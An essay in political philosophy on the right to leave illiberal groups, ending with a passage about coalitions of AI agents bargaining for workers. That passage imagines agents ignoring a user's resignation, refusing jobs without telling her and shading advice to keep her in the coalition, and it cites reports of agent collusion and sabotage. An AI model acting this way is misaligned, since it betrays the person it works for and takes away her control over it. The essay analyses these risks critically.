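Kukathas could accept the result in *Bixler* more easily than most of the reforms Okin proposed. The court only declined to enforce the Church of Scientology's authority over people who had left, as his own account of exit requires. It did not tell Scientologists how to settle disputes among themselves.

### Entrance paths

Ben-Porath wants the state to focus on the society that leavers join. She would keep a narrow right of exit, which protects members from crimes such as rape and forced marriage. She would also add *entrance paths*, public help for adults and older teenagers who want to enter the wider society. The state would leave the group's schools, property and customs as they are, provided that nobody violates members' basic rights.

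Two young people from Warren Jeffs's sect, the FLDS, illustrate the division. Teresa was 17 and had a baby, apparently by a relative twice her age. If she wants to escape abuse, Ben-Porath says, the state must help her, and existing laws on sexual consent and marriage give it the means. Franky lost his belief in Jeffs's teachings in his late teens and moved to a nearby town. Ben-Porath compares his decision to marrying or moving to another city, and sees no reason why the state should have prepared him for it. After leaving, he had no training or connections and fell into substance abuse. She thinks job training, adult education and a way into civic life could have helped him.

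Ben-Porath proposes both legal and social measures. A teenager who has run away may be unable to get a job or medical care without a guardian's consent. Utah lets some homeless and runaway minors become legally independent, and she counts similar laws in 13 states. Among the social measures, community colleges could recruit through organizations of former members, and the state could support those organizations with tax exemptions. Services that help immigrants find housing, open a bank account or see a doctor could do the same for people who have left a closed community. She also suggests that Wisconsin, after losing *Yoder*, could have set up a fund for the adult education of people who had left school early, including any Amish who later struggled to find work.

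Ben-Porath reports no results for these measures. A job programme might help with problems like Franky's lack of training and connections, but Ben-Porath does not compare young people who had such help with those who did not. Her case is that entrance paths give members much of what they need with less moral harm than intervention.

Ben-Porath and Spinner-Halev disagree about who should pay to help people leave. Spinner-Halev would have the Hutterites set aside a fund that gives each leaver "a few thousand dollars". Ben-Porath would use public money. She argues that the Hutterites already lose a member whenever someone leaves, while the wider society gains one and has its belief in free choice confirmed. One objection is that illiberal groups create the costs of leaving and should bear them. She replies that these costs exist because liberals give such priority to moving between groups.

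Her reply works for help that any newcomer would need, such as advice on renting a flat. It is unconvincing when a group has stopped a boy from learning English or kept the value of a man's life's work, because belief in free movement did not cause those losses. Barry's idea of compensation, or a fair division of the costs of parting, would then make the group pay part of the costs. Public money still has a great advantage for the leaver, who can have it at once without asking her former leaders for it or suing them.

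### Children, and adults who never hear of the help

A nine-year-old cannot use an entrance path. Emancipation laws may help a 16-year-old runaway, but by then he has missed most of the schooling he would need. Ben-Porath focuses on adults partly to avoid the dispute over parents' right to raise their children as they see fit. But that dispute matters, because parents who refuse to teach a boy English are making a decision about his life as well as their own, and he may spend years of his adulthood making up for it.

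A state could combine the two approaches. White's standard would give every child basic schooling, and entrance paths would help adults with most of what else they need to leave. The state would have to intervene in the group, but much less than it would to provide an education for autonomy. Kukathas would still distrust the inspectors, with some reason given the history of forced assimilation. A legislature could ease some of that worry by limiting inspectors to checking whether the children can read, write and do arithmetic.

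Adults who don't know that help exists need something other than entrance paths. Ben-Porath intends these paths for people who already wish to leave, and she does not want the state to encourage anyone to go. A college course that recruits through organizations of former members will reach only people who have already met a former member. Meliha, who stayed because others had told her she had nowhere else to live, would not have applied.

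The state can inform people without urging them to leave. Every school could spend an hour teaching older pupils that an adult may leave any religion, that nobody else may keep her wages, and what number to call if she needs somewhere to stay. The lesson asks no pupil to doubt her beliefs, though leaders may still say it undermines their faith. It also gives Teresa a better chance of reporting a crime, because laws she has never heard of do little to protect her. Midwives and registrars can give the same number to women who have left school. A woman who gives birth at home, teaches her children there and never fills in a government form will meet neither, so the state can reach her only by sending somebody to her door.

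## Rights inside the group for those who stay

Even a substantive right of exit, with state help to leave, does not give a woman what she wants if she would rather stay in her group and be treated fairly. Ben-Porath distinguishes people who want to leave because they no longer believe in the group from people who want to leave because it treats them unjustly. Those who have lost their faith need a way out, but a woman who still believes and resents the rule that keeps her silent in meetings might not want to leave if the leaders let her speak.

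Ayelet Shachar, in *The Puzzle of Interlocking Power Hierarchies* (2000), argues that many women value a tradition that also burdens them. If the wider society is hostile, they may feel obliged to stand by their group instead of fighting its rules. Shachar accuses Okin of offering such women an ultimatum, "your rights or your culture". The criticism is a little harsh, since Okin also thought it unjust that women had to choose. It fits Kukathas better, because he gives a woman only the choice to accept the leaders' terms or leave.

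### Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez

Julia Martinez belonged to the Santa Clara Pueblo, a tribe in northern New Mexico that had existed for more than 600 years. In 1939 its council passed the ordinance that Halley discusses, which excluded the children of women who married outsiders but not the children of men who did. Two years later Martinez married a Navajo man, and they raised their children on the reservation. A trial court found that her daughter Audrey and others like her spoke Tewa, took part in the Pueblo's life, and were Santa Claran in culture. Yet Martinez's children could not vote in tribal elections or hold secular office, and when she died they would have no right to inherit her home or even to remain on the reservation.

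Martinez tried to persuade the tribe to change the rule. When that failed, she and Audrey sued the Pueblo and its governor under the Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968, which forbids a tribe to deny anyone under its authority the equal protection of its laws. They lost at trial but won on appeal, where the judges thought the ordinance was too recent, and too poor a guide to who was culturally Santa Claran, to justify treating women and men differently.

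In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to one, without ruling on whether the ordinance was discriminatory. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that nobody can sue a tribe unless Congress has clearly allowed it. The governor did not share the tribe's immunity, but the Act expressly provided only one federal remedy, *habeas corpus*, which lets a judge decide whether a person's detention is lawful. Congress had considered wider federal review and rejected it, so the Court would not add it. The family would have to go back to the tribe's own institutions.

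Habeas corpus protects roughly what the formal right of exit protects. If the Pueblo had locked up Julia Martinez, a federal judge could have freed her. But she was already free to leave, and a grant for a house in Albuquerque would have made leaving easier but would not have helped her children become members.

### What leaving can and cannot do

In *On Exit* (2005), Oonagh Reitman distinguishes three purposes that theorists assign to exit: securing a basic freedom, protecting members from harm, and pressing a group to reform. Some theorists expect exit to serve more than one purpose. According to Fagan, Kymlicka relies on exit both to protect people from oppressive cultures and to make those cultures more liberal.

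Exit secures the basic freedom well. A man who feels bound by conscience to leave his church needs to be able to go, but he doesn't have to threaten anyone, and it makes no difference whether the church misses him or changes its ways.

Exit protects members less reliably than rights inside the group do. If an elder beats his servant, she can stop the beatings by leaving, but only after they have begun, and he may then beat her replacement. The threat of leaving might restrain him beforehand if he needs her and believes she would go. Such a threat could not have helped Audrey Martinez, because she was complaining of exclusion. Ben-Porath quotes Shachar's objection that when exit is the remedy, "those who are the most vulnerable must pay the highest price", while the people who mistreated them carry on as before.

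Exit can help or hinder reform. Leaders have a reason to change a rule if they need the people it is driving away, know why they are leaving, and could keep them by changing it. A colony that keeps losing its mechanics over the same rule will probably reconsider it. The Santa Clara council had much less to fear from exit. The tribe had about 1,350 members, and if Julia Martinez had moved away with her children, it would have lost only one, because the children were not members.

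Departures can also leave reformers too weak to win. Albert Hirschman, whose work Okin used to connect exit with influence, observed that the people who care most about an organization's failings may be the first to leave. Suppose that 100 members of a church vote on whether women may speak in meetings, and 45 are in favour. They need to win over six more. If 15 of them leave, the remaining 30 need to win over 13 of the 55 opponents, and they have probably lost their best speakers. Each of the 15 may have been right to go, but the women who stay are now further from being allowed to speak, and a state that made leaving easier would have contributed to that.

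Reform from within is also difficult. Zucker points out that the obstacles that keep women from leaving a group are also likely to keep them from taking part in its debates. She cites the Parsis of India, where several liberal men led a change that made family law fairer to women, but women had no part in it. Parsi women were lucky to have such reformers. A member who wants to argue for a new rule herself needs some assurance that the leaders will hear her and won't expel her for it.

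### Rights against one's own group

Green (1994) argues in *Internal Minorities and their Rights* that members keep rights against their group whether or not they could leave it. An *internal minority* is made up of people in a minority group, such as women or dissenters, who have less power than its leaders. Liberals give minority groups special protection because a majority can outvote them and ignore their interests. A group's leaders can do the same to an internal minority, so anyone who accepts this reason for protecting the group has the same reason to protect the internal minority from it.

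A minority group with little power in the wider society can still oppress its own members, though a defender of group rights might argue that such groups are too weak to oppress anyone. The Pueblo had almost no influence over elections in New Mexico, but it could decide whether Audrey Martinez kept her mother's house. Green warned that a liberal society that neglected internal minorities could become a "mosaic of tyrannies", a charge that Kukathas later tried to answer.

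Green's argument does not give members every right within the group that they have as citizens. A state may not punish heresy, but a church could hardly remain a church if its priests were free to preach against its creed. Other rights don't restrict what the group teaches, such as protection from violence, a hearing before expulsion, and a say in how the group uses land the member has helped to farm. Equal membership for women is harder to classify because some groups regard the difference between men and women as part of their creed.

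Weinstock (2005), in *Beyond exit rights*, sets out the reasoning that leads liberals to neglect members' rights inside the group. If a member faces no obstacles to leaving but stays despite harsh treatment, the state should infer that she values membership more than an end to that treatment, so it leaves the group alone.

Even if that inference is correct, the conclusion does not follow. Suppose membership would be worth 100 to a woman if the leaders treated her fairly, but their harshness reduces this to 70, and life outside would be worth 60 to her. If she stays, that shows she prefers membership, even with the harshness, to leaving, but not that she accepts the loss of 30 or that the leaders are entitled to impose it. Similarly, a clerk whose employer withholds a tenth of his wages may stay because every other job pays even less, and no court would conclude from this that the employer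 owes him nothing.

This complaint differs from the one about high exit costs. The woman in the example could leave easily, and the state has done everything Okin asked of it about exit. She would still be better off by 30 with a rule that restrained the leaders.

### The need for an outside enforcer

Rights against a group are of little use if the group's leaders decide what they mean, so somebody else has to enforce them. Defenders of group autonomy think outside enforcement does more harm than the rights do good. The trial judge in *Martinez* wrote that the people of Santa Clara should choose which traditions to preserve, "because they must live with the decision every day". The judge thought that overruling them, even for good reasons, was "to destroy cultural identity under the guise of saving it."

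Marshall added that a federal hearing would itself weaken a tribe's authority, even if the tribe won, and that many tribes could not afford to defend themselves. When Congress was considering the Act, the Mescalero Apache council warned that one "perpetually dissatisfied" member could disrupt a whole tribal government. Kukathas objects more generally to outside demands for changes in a group's practices, calling them "intolerance and moral dogmatism" in a passage that Shachar quotes.

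The trial judge's argument depends on who counts as the people of Santa Clara. Audrey Martinez also lived with the decision every day, but it denied her a vote on the matter. Justice Byron White, the lone dissenter at the U.S. Supreme Court, objected that the majority had left her rights to "the very tribal authorities alleged to have violated them". The council made the Pueblo's laws and judged disputes about them, so she would have had to ask it to rule against itself.

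White also thought that a federal judge could strike down an unlawful rule without telling the tribe what to put in its place. That distinction is useful for many rules, but it doesn't help the tribe much here. If a judge strikes down the part of the ordinance that excludes women's children, outsiders have decided that the Pueblo may not define itself through its men. The objection is therefore strong against internal rights that determine who belongs, but much weaker against a right to notice and a fair hearing, which Canadian courts gave the Lakeside Hutterites without questioning their beliefs.

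An enforcer can also apply different rights to different groups. Congress adapted the 1968 Act to tribal life, for example by not forbidding tribes to establish a religion and not requiring juries in civil cases. Congress could have gone further and helped tribes set up courts independent of their councils. Julia Martinez would then have had an impartial judge who knew the Pueblo's history, though the judge might still have ruled against her because of that history.

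### Shachar's division of authority

Shachar thinks liberals have wrongly assumed that either the group or the state must control a whole area of life. She also criticizes Kukathas for treating the two as separate worlds. If a state simply defers to a group, it may turn customs that were still changing into fixed law. In *Martinez*, for example, the trial judge deferred to the ordinance as an expression of the tribe's traditional values, although it was only 36 years old.

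Her alternative is *transformative accommodation*. Hleihel, Shahar and Yefet, in *Transforming “Transformative Accommodation”* (2024), set out its three principles.

1. The group and the state each decide different parts of the same dispute.
2. Neither has a monopoly over an area that affects people both as members and as citizens.
3. Members have clearly defined opportunities to opt out.

Leaders who know that their members can turn to another authority should have a reason to treat them better. In *Transformative accommodation*, a chapter of her 2001 book, Shachar presents the conflict between group and state as a chance to improve both.

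The Israeli Supreme Court split one dispute in this way. A Muslim woman had a daughter outside marriage and asked a sharia court to declare a man the father, so that he would have to support the child. The court refused, because under Muslim family law a man has no legal tie to a child born outside marriage unless he acknowledges it. A civil court also turned her away, because Israeli law gave sharia courts sole authority over the paternity of Muslims. The Supreme Court let the religious ruling stand, so the man was still not the girl's father for religious purposes. But it held that a civil court could order the biological father to pay support under a secular law that applies to all parents. Shachar tells the story mainly as a warning, since without that law the girl would have received no support.

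A similar division of authority at Santa Clara would let the council decide who is a member and who may hold office, while another body decided whether someone who had lived on the reservation all her life could keep her mother's home. Audrey Martinez would have had a secure place to live, but no vote. The tribe might reply that controlling its land matters as much to its survival as controlling its membership.

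Israel has since tried something close to Shachar's scheme. Until 2001, only sharia courts could decide Israeli Muslims' family disputes. A new law then allowed Muslims to take most of these disputes, though not marriage and divorce themselves, to civil family courts. Women's organizations had campaigned for the law because they believed civil judges would treat wives better. Hleihel and colleagues compared how the two kinds of court ruled when wives sued their husbands for maintenance.

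The sharia courts behaved as Shachar would predict. While the law was still a proposal, their judges began changing their practice to raise wives' awards, partly to prevent the law from passing. But the civil courts, whose judges were mostly Jewish women, interpreted Islamic law in conservative ways that consistently disadvantaged Muslim wives. Hleihel and colleagues attribute this partly to a prejudice that Islamic law is patriarchal by nature and cannot change. They fear that the sharia courts may now abandon their reforms, since they no longer have to compete with more generous civil courts.

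The Israeli law departed from Shachar's principles by requiring civil judges to apply religious law, so wives could go to a second court but the same rules still applied. The results therefore don't refute her scheme, but they do undermine the assumption, common among its supporters and critics, that only the religious side will need to improve. A member who takes her leaders to an outside court needs a judge who understands her tradition at least as well as they do, or who can apply some other law.

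### The state as a cause of the problem

Shachar's scheme still presents the state as coming to a member's aid. Zucker objects that most writers on internal minorities treat the state as a bystander, free to step in or stay out. On that view, the state can send in the police or leave women to find their own way out, and Zucker thinks neither option suits most women. A wife seldom benefits when the state jails her husband, and she may not want to leave her community.

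States have often helped to create the rules that these writers debate. In Canada, the Indian Act of 1869 took Indian status from women who married men without it. Women who lost their status could also lose their right to inherit and to live on reserve land. Zucker says this was not a long-standing Indigenous tradition, and Green reports that in a 1995 case, a Canadian court accepted expert evidence that membership had been much more fluid before the Act. Parliament ended the penalty in 1985, but by then many bands had male leaders and little money, and refused to take the women and their descendants back. Some differences in how men and women passed on status remained until 2019.

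In South Africa, colonial courts and officials wrote down a version of African customary law that treated women as permanent minors, who could not make contracts or own property in their own names and needed a male guardian to go to court. A later government that defers to this code as African tradition is deferring partly to rules made by the colonial state it succeeded.

The Santa Clara ordinance shares a little of this history. The council passed it under a constitution that the tribe adopted in 1935 and the federal government approved. This approval does not show that federal officials wanted women's children excluded, but it makes it harder to describe the ordinance as the work of the tribe alone, or the United States as an outsider to the dispute.

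Zucker concludes that a state should first correct its own contribution to the oppression of group members. In Israel, Bedouin women in oppressive marriages face discriminatory barriers to family courts and welfare payments, and the state can remove those barriers without prosecuting anyone. She would also replace the choice between staying and leaving with *gradational exit*, in which a member can withdraw from one practice without giving up the rest of her life in the group. For example, a woman with an income and a lawyer could leave a polygamous marriage and still live near her relatives.

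Gradational exit is probably the most useful proposal for women who want to stay, because it does not require courts to rewrite a group's rules. But it works only when there is a practice a member can withdraw from, and Julia Martinez could not withdraw from a rule about other people's status. A group may also respond to a partial exit by expelling the member entirely, as Gloriavale's leaders nearly always could because they controlled their members' homes. Members who use gradational exit therefore still need some protection within the group.

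### Protection in proportion to exit costs

The harder it is for members to leave a group, the more internal protection they may need. *An Organizational Coase Theorem*, a paper in institutional economics, treats exit and constitutional limits as partial substitutes. Any large organization has to put some people in charge, so its members lose some control over their lives. They can limit that loss by moving to another organization or by restricting what the people in charge may do. Restrictions take resources to maintain, and members need them less as leaving gets easier. Members always need some restrictions, though, because no member can find an organization that suits her in every respect.

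In the exit-cost model, the leaders could add burdens worth 70 before the member had a reason to leave, but only 20 if leaving cost her nothing. Rules that stopped them from adding more than 20 would protect her just as well as abolishing the exit cost. Those rules would have to prevent burdens worth 50, which equals her exit cost. If the state paid for her first year outside and reduced that cost to 10, the rules would have to prevent burdens worth only 10.

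If a group owed its members more the harder it was for them to leave, a chess club could run itself almost as it pleased, since a member who dislikes the committee can play elsewhere. A church at the centre of its members' social lives would owe them notice and a hearing before it expelled them. A community that owns its members' houses and employs them all would also have to give them an independent tribunal and some say in its rules. Leaders could escape some of these duties by making it easier to leave, perhaps by paying wages that members could save or letting them see relatives outside the community.

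Members need protection from their leaders' extra power however the leaders came by it, so a group may face stricter rules because it opened a good clinic. The rules need not imply that the group did anything wrong. A practical difficulty is that some members would lose much more than others by leaving. A single man with a trade may lose little by leaving a colony in which a mother of six would lose everything. Protections based on the average member would be too weak for her, so they should be based on what leaving would mean for the members who would find it hardest.

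The exchange also has a limit. The woman who would lose only 10 by leaving could still be 30 better off if her leaders treated her fairly. Easy exit limits how badly they can treat her, but it does not give her the fair treatment she wants. Some protections, such as those against violence, should not depend on how hard it is to leave, because neither a chess club nor a colony has the right to beat its members.

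Leaving would have meant Julia Martinez giving up her home and her place in Santa Clara Pueblo, which she could not have replaced, so on this proposal she had a strong claim to internal protection. Her tribe also had unusually good reasons to distrust an outside enforcer. How hard it is to leave can indicate how much protection a member should have, but not necessarily who should provide it. A court shared by several pueblos, with judges from outside Santa Clara, might have been independent enough for her and familiar enough for the tribal council to accept.

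## People who depend on a coalition of AI agents

Julia Martinez's tribe was centuries old, but a group could gain control of people's homes and livelihoods within a few years, even if its members shared no faith or ancestry. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, could create such a group by bargaining together for their users.

Imagine that 40,000 self-employed cleaners, carers, drivers and electricians in one city each have an agent that finds them work, negotiates the price and pays their bills. Each person is the *principal* of her agent, meaning the person it acts for. The agents agree to refuse any job below a common price, and everyone's earnings rise. The agents are now a *coalition of AI agents*, a set of agents that act for different principals and have bound themselves to act together. The coalition later rents flats in bulk, insures members against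 illness, and screens out customers who are violent or don't pay. It also arranges childcare swaps and introduces members who might get on. After five years Ruth, a carer with two children, gets her work, her flat, her insurance and most of her friends through the coalition.

Then the coalition adopts stricter rules. Members may not criticize it in public or meet anyone it has expelled, and they must let it read their private messages. A liberal state could not impose these rules on its citizens, so the coalition is now an illiberal group. Ruth can still cancel her membership, and a defender of the formal right of exit would say that the state owes her nothing more.

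### What agents do for people now

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its Claude models trade belongings on behalf of 69 employees. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that the agents interviewed each person for less than ten minutes, then struck 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars. Nobody approved the deals beforehand, and one man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

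Agents of this kind are also reaching ordinary consumers. *Agents* (Choudary, 2026) describes two new ones, Muse and Instinct, that can search for and evaluate offers and will eventually be able to buy things. Researchers have begun to test how well a person's own agent bargains under pressure from an institution, for example in *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026).

Each agent in these coalitions works for one person. The evidence about coalitions comes from artificial tasks. *SCARCE* (2026) describes AI coding agents that compete for slots. Some agreed to take turns, then passed up a better slot to keep the agreement. Coalitions also gave slots to a favoured agent when other agents had similar claims.

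In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents cross a board of coloured squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each step. On some boards, one agent could reach the goal with its own chips, while the other would score nothing unless its partner helped. The agents did badly on these unequal boards. Contracts that the agents negotiated and software enforced could produce better results than ordinary trading. In some versions, an agent that had promised a chip and could not supply it scored zero.

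Larger groups of agents are less reliable. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes true multiagent systems as "still in their infancy" and reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in its experiments.

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues expect a vast economy of AI agents with few barriers between it and the human economy. They think it could coordinate people's activities better than ever before but also make inequality worse.

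*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) considers a future in which every worker has an AI agent that bargains for her, and argues that this is unlikely to stop firms from automating too much. When a firm automates, some of the harm reaches other firms through the market for their products, and a bargain between the firm and its own workers doesn't address that harm. The paper also argues that there are too many firms to sustain an agreement among themselves.

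Ruth's coalition is therefore a projection. Agents can already bargain for individuals and keep simple agreements with one another, but trading second-hand goods in an office market is much easier than housing and insuring 40,000 people.

### Releasing the agent

Ruth could leave the coalition while her agent stayed in it. Suppose she resigns, but the coalition's software ignores her resignation, and her agent has promised that for the next two years it will refuse any job below the common price. A care home that hires only through agents then offers her work at slightly less than that price. Her agent turns it down, perhaps without telling her. Marian Guinn's elders also denied that her resignation had changed anything, but they did not respond to job offers on her behalf.

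The coalition has reason to want binding promises. Wyse and colleagues point out that an AI agent's assurances may not be credible, since people can start and stop agents at will and an agent may have no lasting reputation to protect. If each agent could abandon the common price whenever a customer offered it a little more work, the price would soon collapse.

That is a good reason to bind the agents of current members, but not those of people who have left. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) quotes a standard statement of American agency law, under which an agent acts for a principal "subject to the principal's right of control". A program that keeps obeying the coalition after Ruth tells it to stop is not her agent in that sense. Desai and Riedl treat the law of human agents as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and control by the principal is one of the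 goals. They do not want courts simply to apply that law to software.

Kukathas's formal right rules out the use of force or law to keep a member in, and a line of code is not obviously force or law. But Ruth cannot end the two-year promise at any price, so it works like a locked gate. Kukathas would, however, treat a 500-dollar deposit that she would lose by leaving as a mere cost.

Ruth could delete her agent and get another, but she might lose five years of records showing that she is punctual and good with dementia patients. When the coalition releases her agent, it should release those records too. It can fairly keep other information, such as the lowest price it would accept from the city's hospital, because the remaining 39,999 members would suffer if she took that to a competitor. Separating her records from the coalition's information could be difficult if the agent learned both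 in the same negotiations.

Ruth still has some obligations after her release. If a patient is relying on her for Thursday, she should turn up or find a replacement. If the coalition bought a year's insurance expecting her to pay 40 dollars a month, and six months remain, it can reasonably ask her for the 240 dollars unless someone else takes her place. These obligations come from things she received or promised as a member. The two-year promise would instead let the coalition govern work she does after leaving.

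The release of her agent does not make Ruth independent either, because she could have a new agent by the evening and still live in the coalition's flat.

### Does bargaining deserve the toleration owed to conscience?

Kukathas defends illiberal groups mainly because people follow their consciences together with others, but most of the 40,000 joined to earn more. If a court ordered the coalition to lower its prices by 5 per cent, they would lose money, but few of them would have to do anything they thought wrong. Members of a Hutterite colony forced to divide its land would have to act against their consciences.

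Some bargaining involves conscience. A carer may think it wrong to replace striking workers, and a Muslim driver may want an agent that refuses loans with interest. Kukathas would be reluctant to let officials decide which associations are sincere, but a court can ask what a particular rule requires of people without judging the whole coalition. It can protect the driver's refusal of interest while treating the common price as a business matter.

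The coalition may also enforce rules that nobody believes in. Gloriavale's leaders at least believe in the rules they enforce. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025) models a mediator that proposes compromises for agents to vote on. In the simplest version, an agent votes for any proposal that is closer to its ideal than its coalition's current position. A ban on meeting expelled members could pass this way as part of a larger package, even though no person wanted it. Human committees also produce compromises that nobody loves, but their members usually know what they voted for.

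This makes acquiescence a weak basis for the coalition's authority, since Ruth can hardly go along with a rule she has never heard of. Even people who see the results may not realize that they are doing badly. In two of the trial markets in Project Deal, Anthropic gave some participants a weaker model. The stronger agents sold the same item for $2.68 more on average, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet people rated the stronger agents' deals 4.05 and the weaker agents' deals 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. If the coalition's members don't complain, it may only be because they can't see what they are missing.

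In *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (2026), Candelon, Andres and Manchon argue that shoppers, workers and voters should have a say in how agents divide the gains from an exchange. A coalition could adopt a modest version of this by telling members about each proposed rule in plain words and letting them vote on the important ones themselves. Their acquiescence would then be better evidence of consent, though still weak evidence for members who would lose too much by leaving.

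Kukathas warns against a state strong enough to correct groups, and the warning has some force here, because a government that could rewrite the instructions of every citizen's agent would have dangerous power. But a coalition that reads its members' messages and controls their rent has similar power over them, so someone who fears concentrated power has reason to limit both the government and the coalition.

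Customers also need protection, which a right of exit does not give them. If every carer in the city charges the same price, a pensioner who needs help washing must pay it or go without. Heitzig (2026), in *Does the grand coalition form?*, a mathematical study of binding agreements, warns that agents could form a coalition that is efficient for their principals but acts as a cartel towards everyone else. Liberal toleration is no reason to exempt such a coalition from competition law.

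### When most of the economy belongs to coalitions

Kukathas requires a wider society that people can enter when they leave a group. Ruth has such a society as long as many employers and landlords deal with people outside her coalition. If coalitions come to cover most of the economy, she will need another coalition to admit her, and each is free to refuse.

Agents could make it much easier to form a new group than it is for people leaving a religious community. If 200 carers disliked the new rules, their agents might find one another in minutes and draw up a new agreement by the afternoon. The carers would not need to clear land or build a village. A defender of the archipelago could fairly say that new islands have never been so easy to create. But the carers would still need flats, and the old coalition might have leased most of those they could afford.

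Whether people can leave a coalition depends heavily on whether other coalitions decide separately whether to accept them. Suppose Ruth applies to ten coalitions and each has an even chance of rejecting her. The chance that all ten reject her is about one in a thousand if they decide independently, but one in two if they all rely on the same blacklist. An economy with ten coalitions may therefore look open even when none will accept her. A state that wanted leavers to have somewhere to go would need to prevent coalitions from punishing people for leaving other coalitions, even if no single coalition was large.

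The extreme case is a coalition of everybody, which Heitzig calls the *grand coalition*. It would leave no wider society, so Kukathas's condition would fail completely. *The AI Layoff Trap* gives one reason to doubt that firms could sustain such a coalition. But Ruth's outside option could become very poor long before everyone had joined.

### Joining by contract as an adult

Pearl Valor was born at Gloriavale, whereas Ruth joined the coalition at 30. Ruth had lived outside the coalition, had a job and signed a contract. Locke would have thought this a great improvement. Okin's worry that a girl's elders have made her unable to live anywhere else also does not apply to Ruth.

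Joining as an adult adds little to Kukathas's case. He requires only that members acquiesce, and he would treat a clause binding Ruth to stay for life as void, like Standtrue's lifelong commitment. She may owe six months' insurance under her contract, but it cannot oblige her to stay.

The contract also becomes weaker evidence of Ruth's consent as circumstances change. She agreed to a common price and a cheaper insurance policy, but not to depend on the coalition for her home, because it had no homes to offer then. If the contract let the coalition change its rules at any time, her signature shows that she trusted the coalition, but not that she accepted the rules it later made. Her agent may also have signed for her, in which case she might not have known that the rules could change.

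People who join later have even less choice. Suppose life outside was worth 90 to a typical carer when the coalition began, but falls to 20 once most customers hire only through the coalition. Someone who joins in the first month has a decent alternative. Someone who signs the same contract five years later may do so because she has no acceptable alternative, which would make her choice non-voluntary on Olsaretti's account. Ruth's two children never signed anything. If they grow up with agents the coalition supplies and friends it chose, they will be closer to Valor's position than to their mother's.

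### When the member's adviser is her own agent

Okin wanted people to know about other lives and be able to take them up. Ruth's agent could help her with both by searching vacancies in every nearby town, comparing rents and school places, and showing her a budget for her first six months outside. Nobody at Gloriavale had such an adviser, and no lesson about the right to leave a religion could give such detailed help.

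Ruth's ability to leave depends on whether her agent gives her honest advice. The coalition might require members' agents not to show them competing offers, or to describe such offers as risky. An agent might also put the coalition first without being told to, as the coding agents in *SCARCE* did when they gave up a better slot to keep to an arrangement. When an agent works for a person, she loses out if it is loyal to other agents. Ruth would then learn about the outside from a source that had a reason to keep her in, and she might trust it more than she would trust a leader.

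Desai and Riedl find that computer science has so far left out two parts of agency law that would help Ruth: the duty of loyalty and the rules on conflicts of interest. They want developers to include both when training agents. A duty of loyalty would require the agent to tell her about a better job elsewhere. If the coalition had forbidden this, the agent would at least have to disclose that it could not advise her freely, so that she could ask someone else.

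Even a loyal agent may know too little about Ruth. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel to the office market, agents traded books for people after a five-minute chat with each of them. The agents correctly predicted which of two books a person would prefer for 61 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Anthropic thought this was surprisingly good for so short a conversation, and an agent that had worked for Ruth for five years would have far more to go on. But it would mostly have seen her choose among things the coalition offered, so it might have no idea how she would feel about moving to a village where she knew nobody.

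Okin's pattern, in which the people with most reason to leave are least able to, could arise here without any difference in culture or sex. A well-paid electrician can buy a better agent, while a struggling carer uses a cheaper one that finds fewer alternatives and negotiates worse terms. In Project Deal, 28 people had the stronger model in one mixed market and the weaker model in the other, and 11 of them preferred what the weaker one had got them. These were small trades among colleagues, so they are little evidence of how people would judge a job or a home. But they suggest that Ruth's own satisfaction with her agent would be a poor measure of how well it serves her.

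An inspector could also find out by copying an agent, removing the coalition's instructions from the copy, and asking both versions what Ruth would earn if she left. If the original estimates 1,500 dollars a month and the altered copy estimates 2,400, the instructions are distorting the original's advice. Software is easier to examine this way than a human community, because nobody can rerun a Gloriavale woman's life with different elders. The test would not reveal what Ruth would want if she had spent the last five years with the altered copy. She would also need a way to get the altered copy's answer, perhaps through an independent agent that advises every member once a year and has no stake in whether they stay.

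### Ending an agreement and leaving it

Heitzig compares two rules for ending a binding agreement. Under *unilateral termination*, any member can end it. Under *unanimous termination*, all its members must consent, as must all members of any larger agreement built on it. Both rules require all members to sign at the start. If the city's carers have joined a national agreement and their own agreement ends, the national one ends too, because one of its signatories no longer exists.

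Neither rule gives Ruth a right of exit. Unilateral termination would let her dissolve the coalition for all 40,000 members, so anyone with a grievance could threaten everyone else's insurance. Under unanimous termination, she could not get out unless every member agreed to end the coalition. She needs to be able to leave while the others stay together, a case Heitzig explicitly does not analyse.

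The results still bear on how much a coalition gains by locking members in. Heitzig assumes that members produce the most in total when they all cooperate, that each agreement gives every signatory a share of its gains, and that members act on what they expect to receive over time. Under these assumptions, Heitzig proves that if the members ever reach the grand coalition, which includes all of them, they will stay in it under either rule. Roughly, anyone who would want to break it up could already have done better by preventing it from forming.

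Proving that the grand coalition will form at all is harder, especially when the negotiators are fast. If people discount the future at 5 per cent a year, a one-year delay reduces the long-run value of cooperating by about 5 per cent, while a one-minute delay reduces it by about a ten-millionth. Agents that can make a new offer every minute lose almost nothing each time they hold out for a larger share, so they may hold out for a very long time.

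Heitzig advises designers of software agents to have the agents share an agreement's long-term gains instead of each period's gains and, where possible, to require unanimous consent to end the agreement. Agents could do this easily by putting money in escrow, posting bonds that they forfeit on leaving, or letting a shared program carry out the agreement. A member could still leave, but would need the others' cooperation.

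An important caveat for Ruth is that the model behind this advice contains no private information, mistakes or changes in the outside world, so within it an agreement that is hard to end can never become a trap. Heitzig says irrevocability is "costless here in a way it certainly is not in practice".

Such a trap could arise between two translators, Ines and Paul. Working alone, Ines would make 50 and Paul 10. Together they make 100, so they gain 40 by cooperating. They split the gain equally, which gives Ines 70 and Paul 30. A year later, Paul has learned a language that is in demand and could make 40 alone. If they bargained again, they would gain only 10 by cooperating, and an equal split would give Ines 55 and Paul 45.

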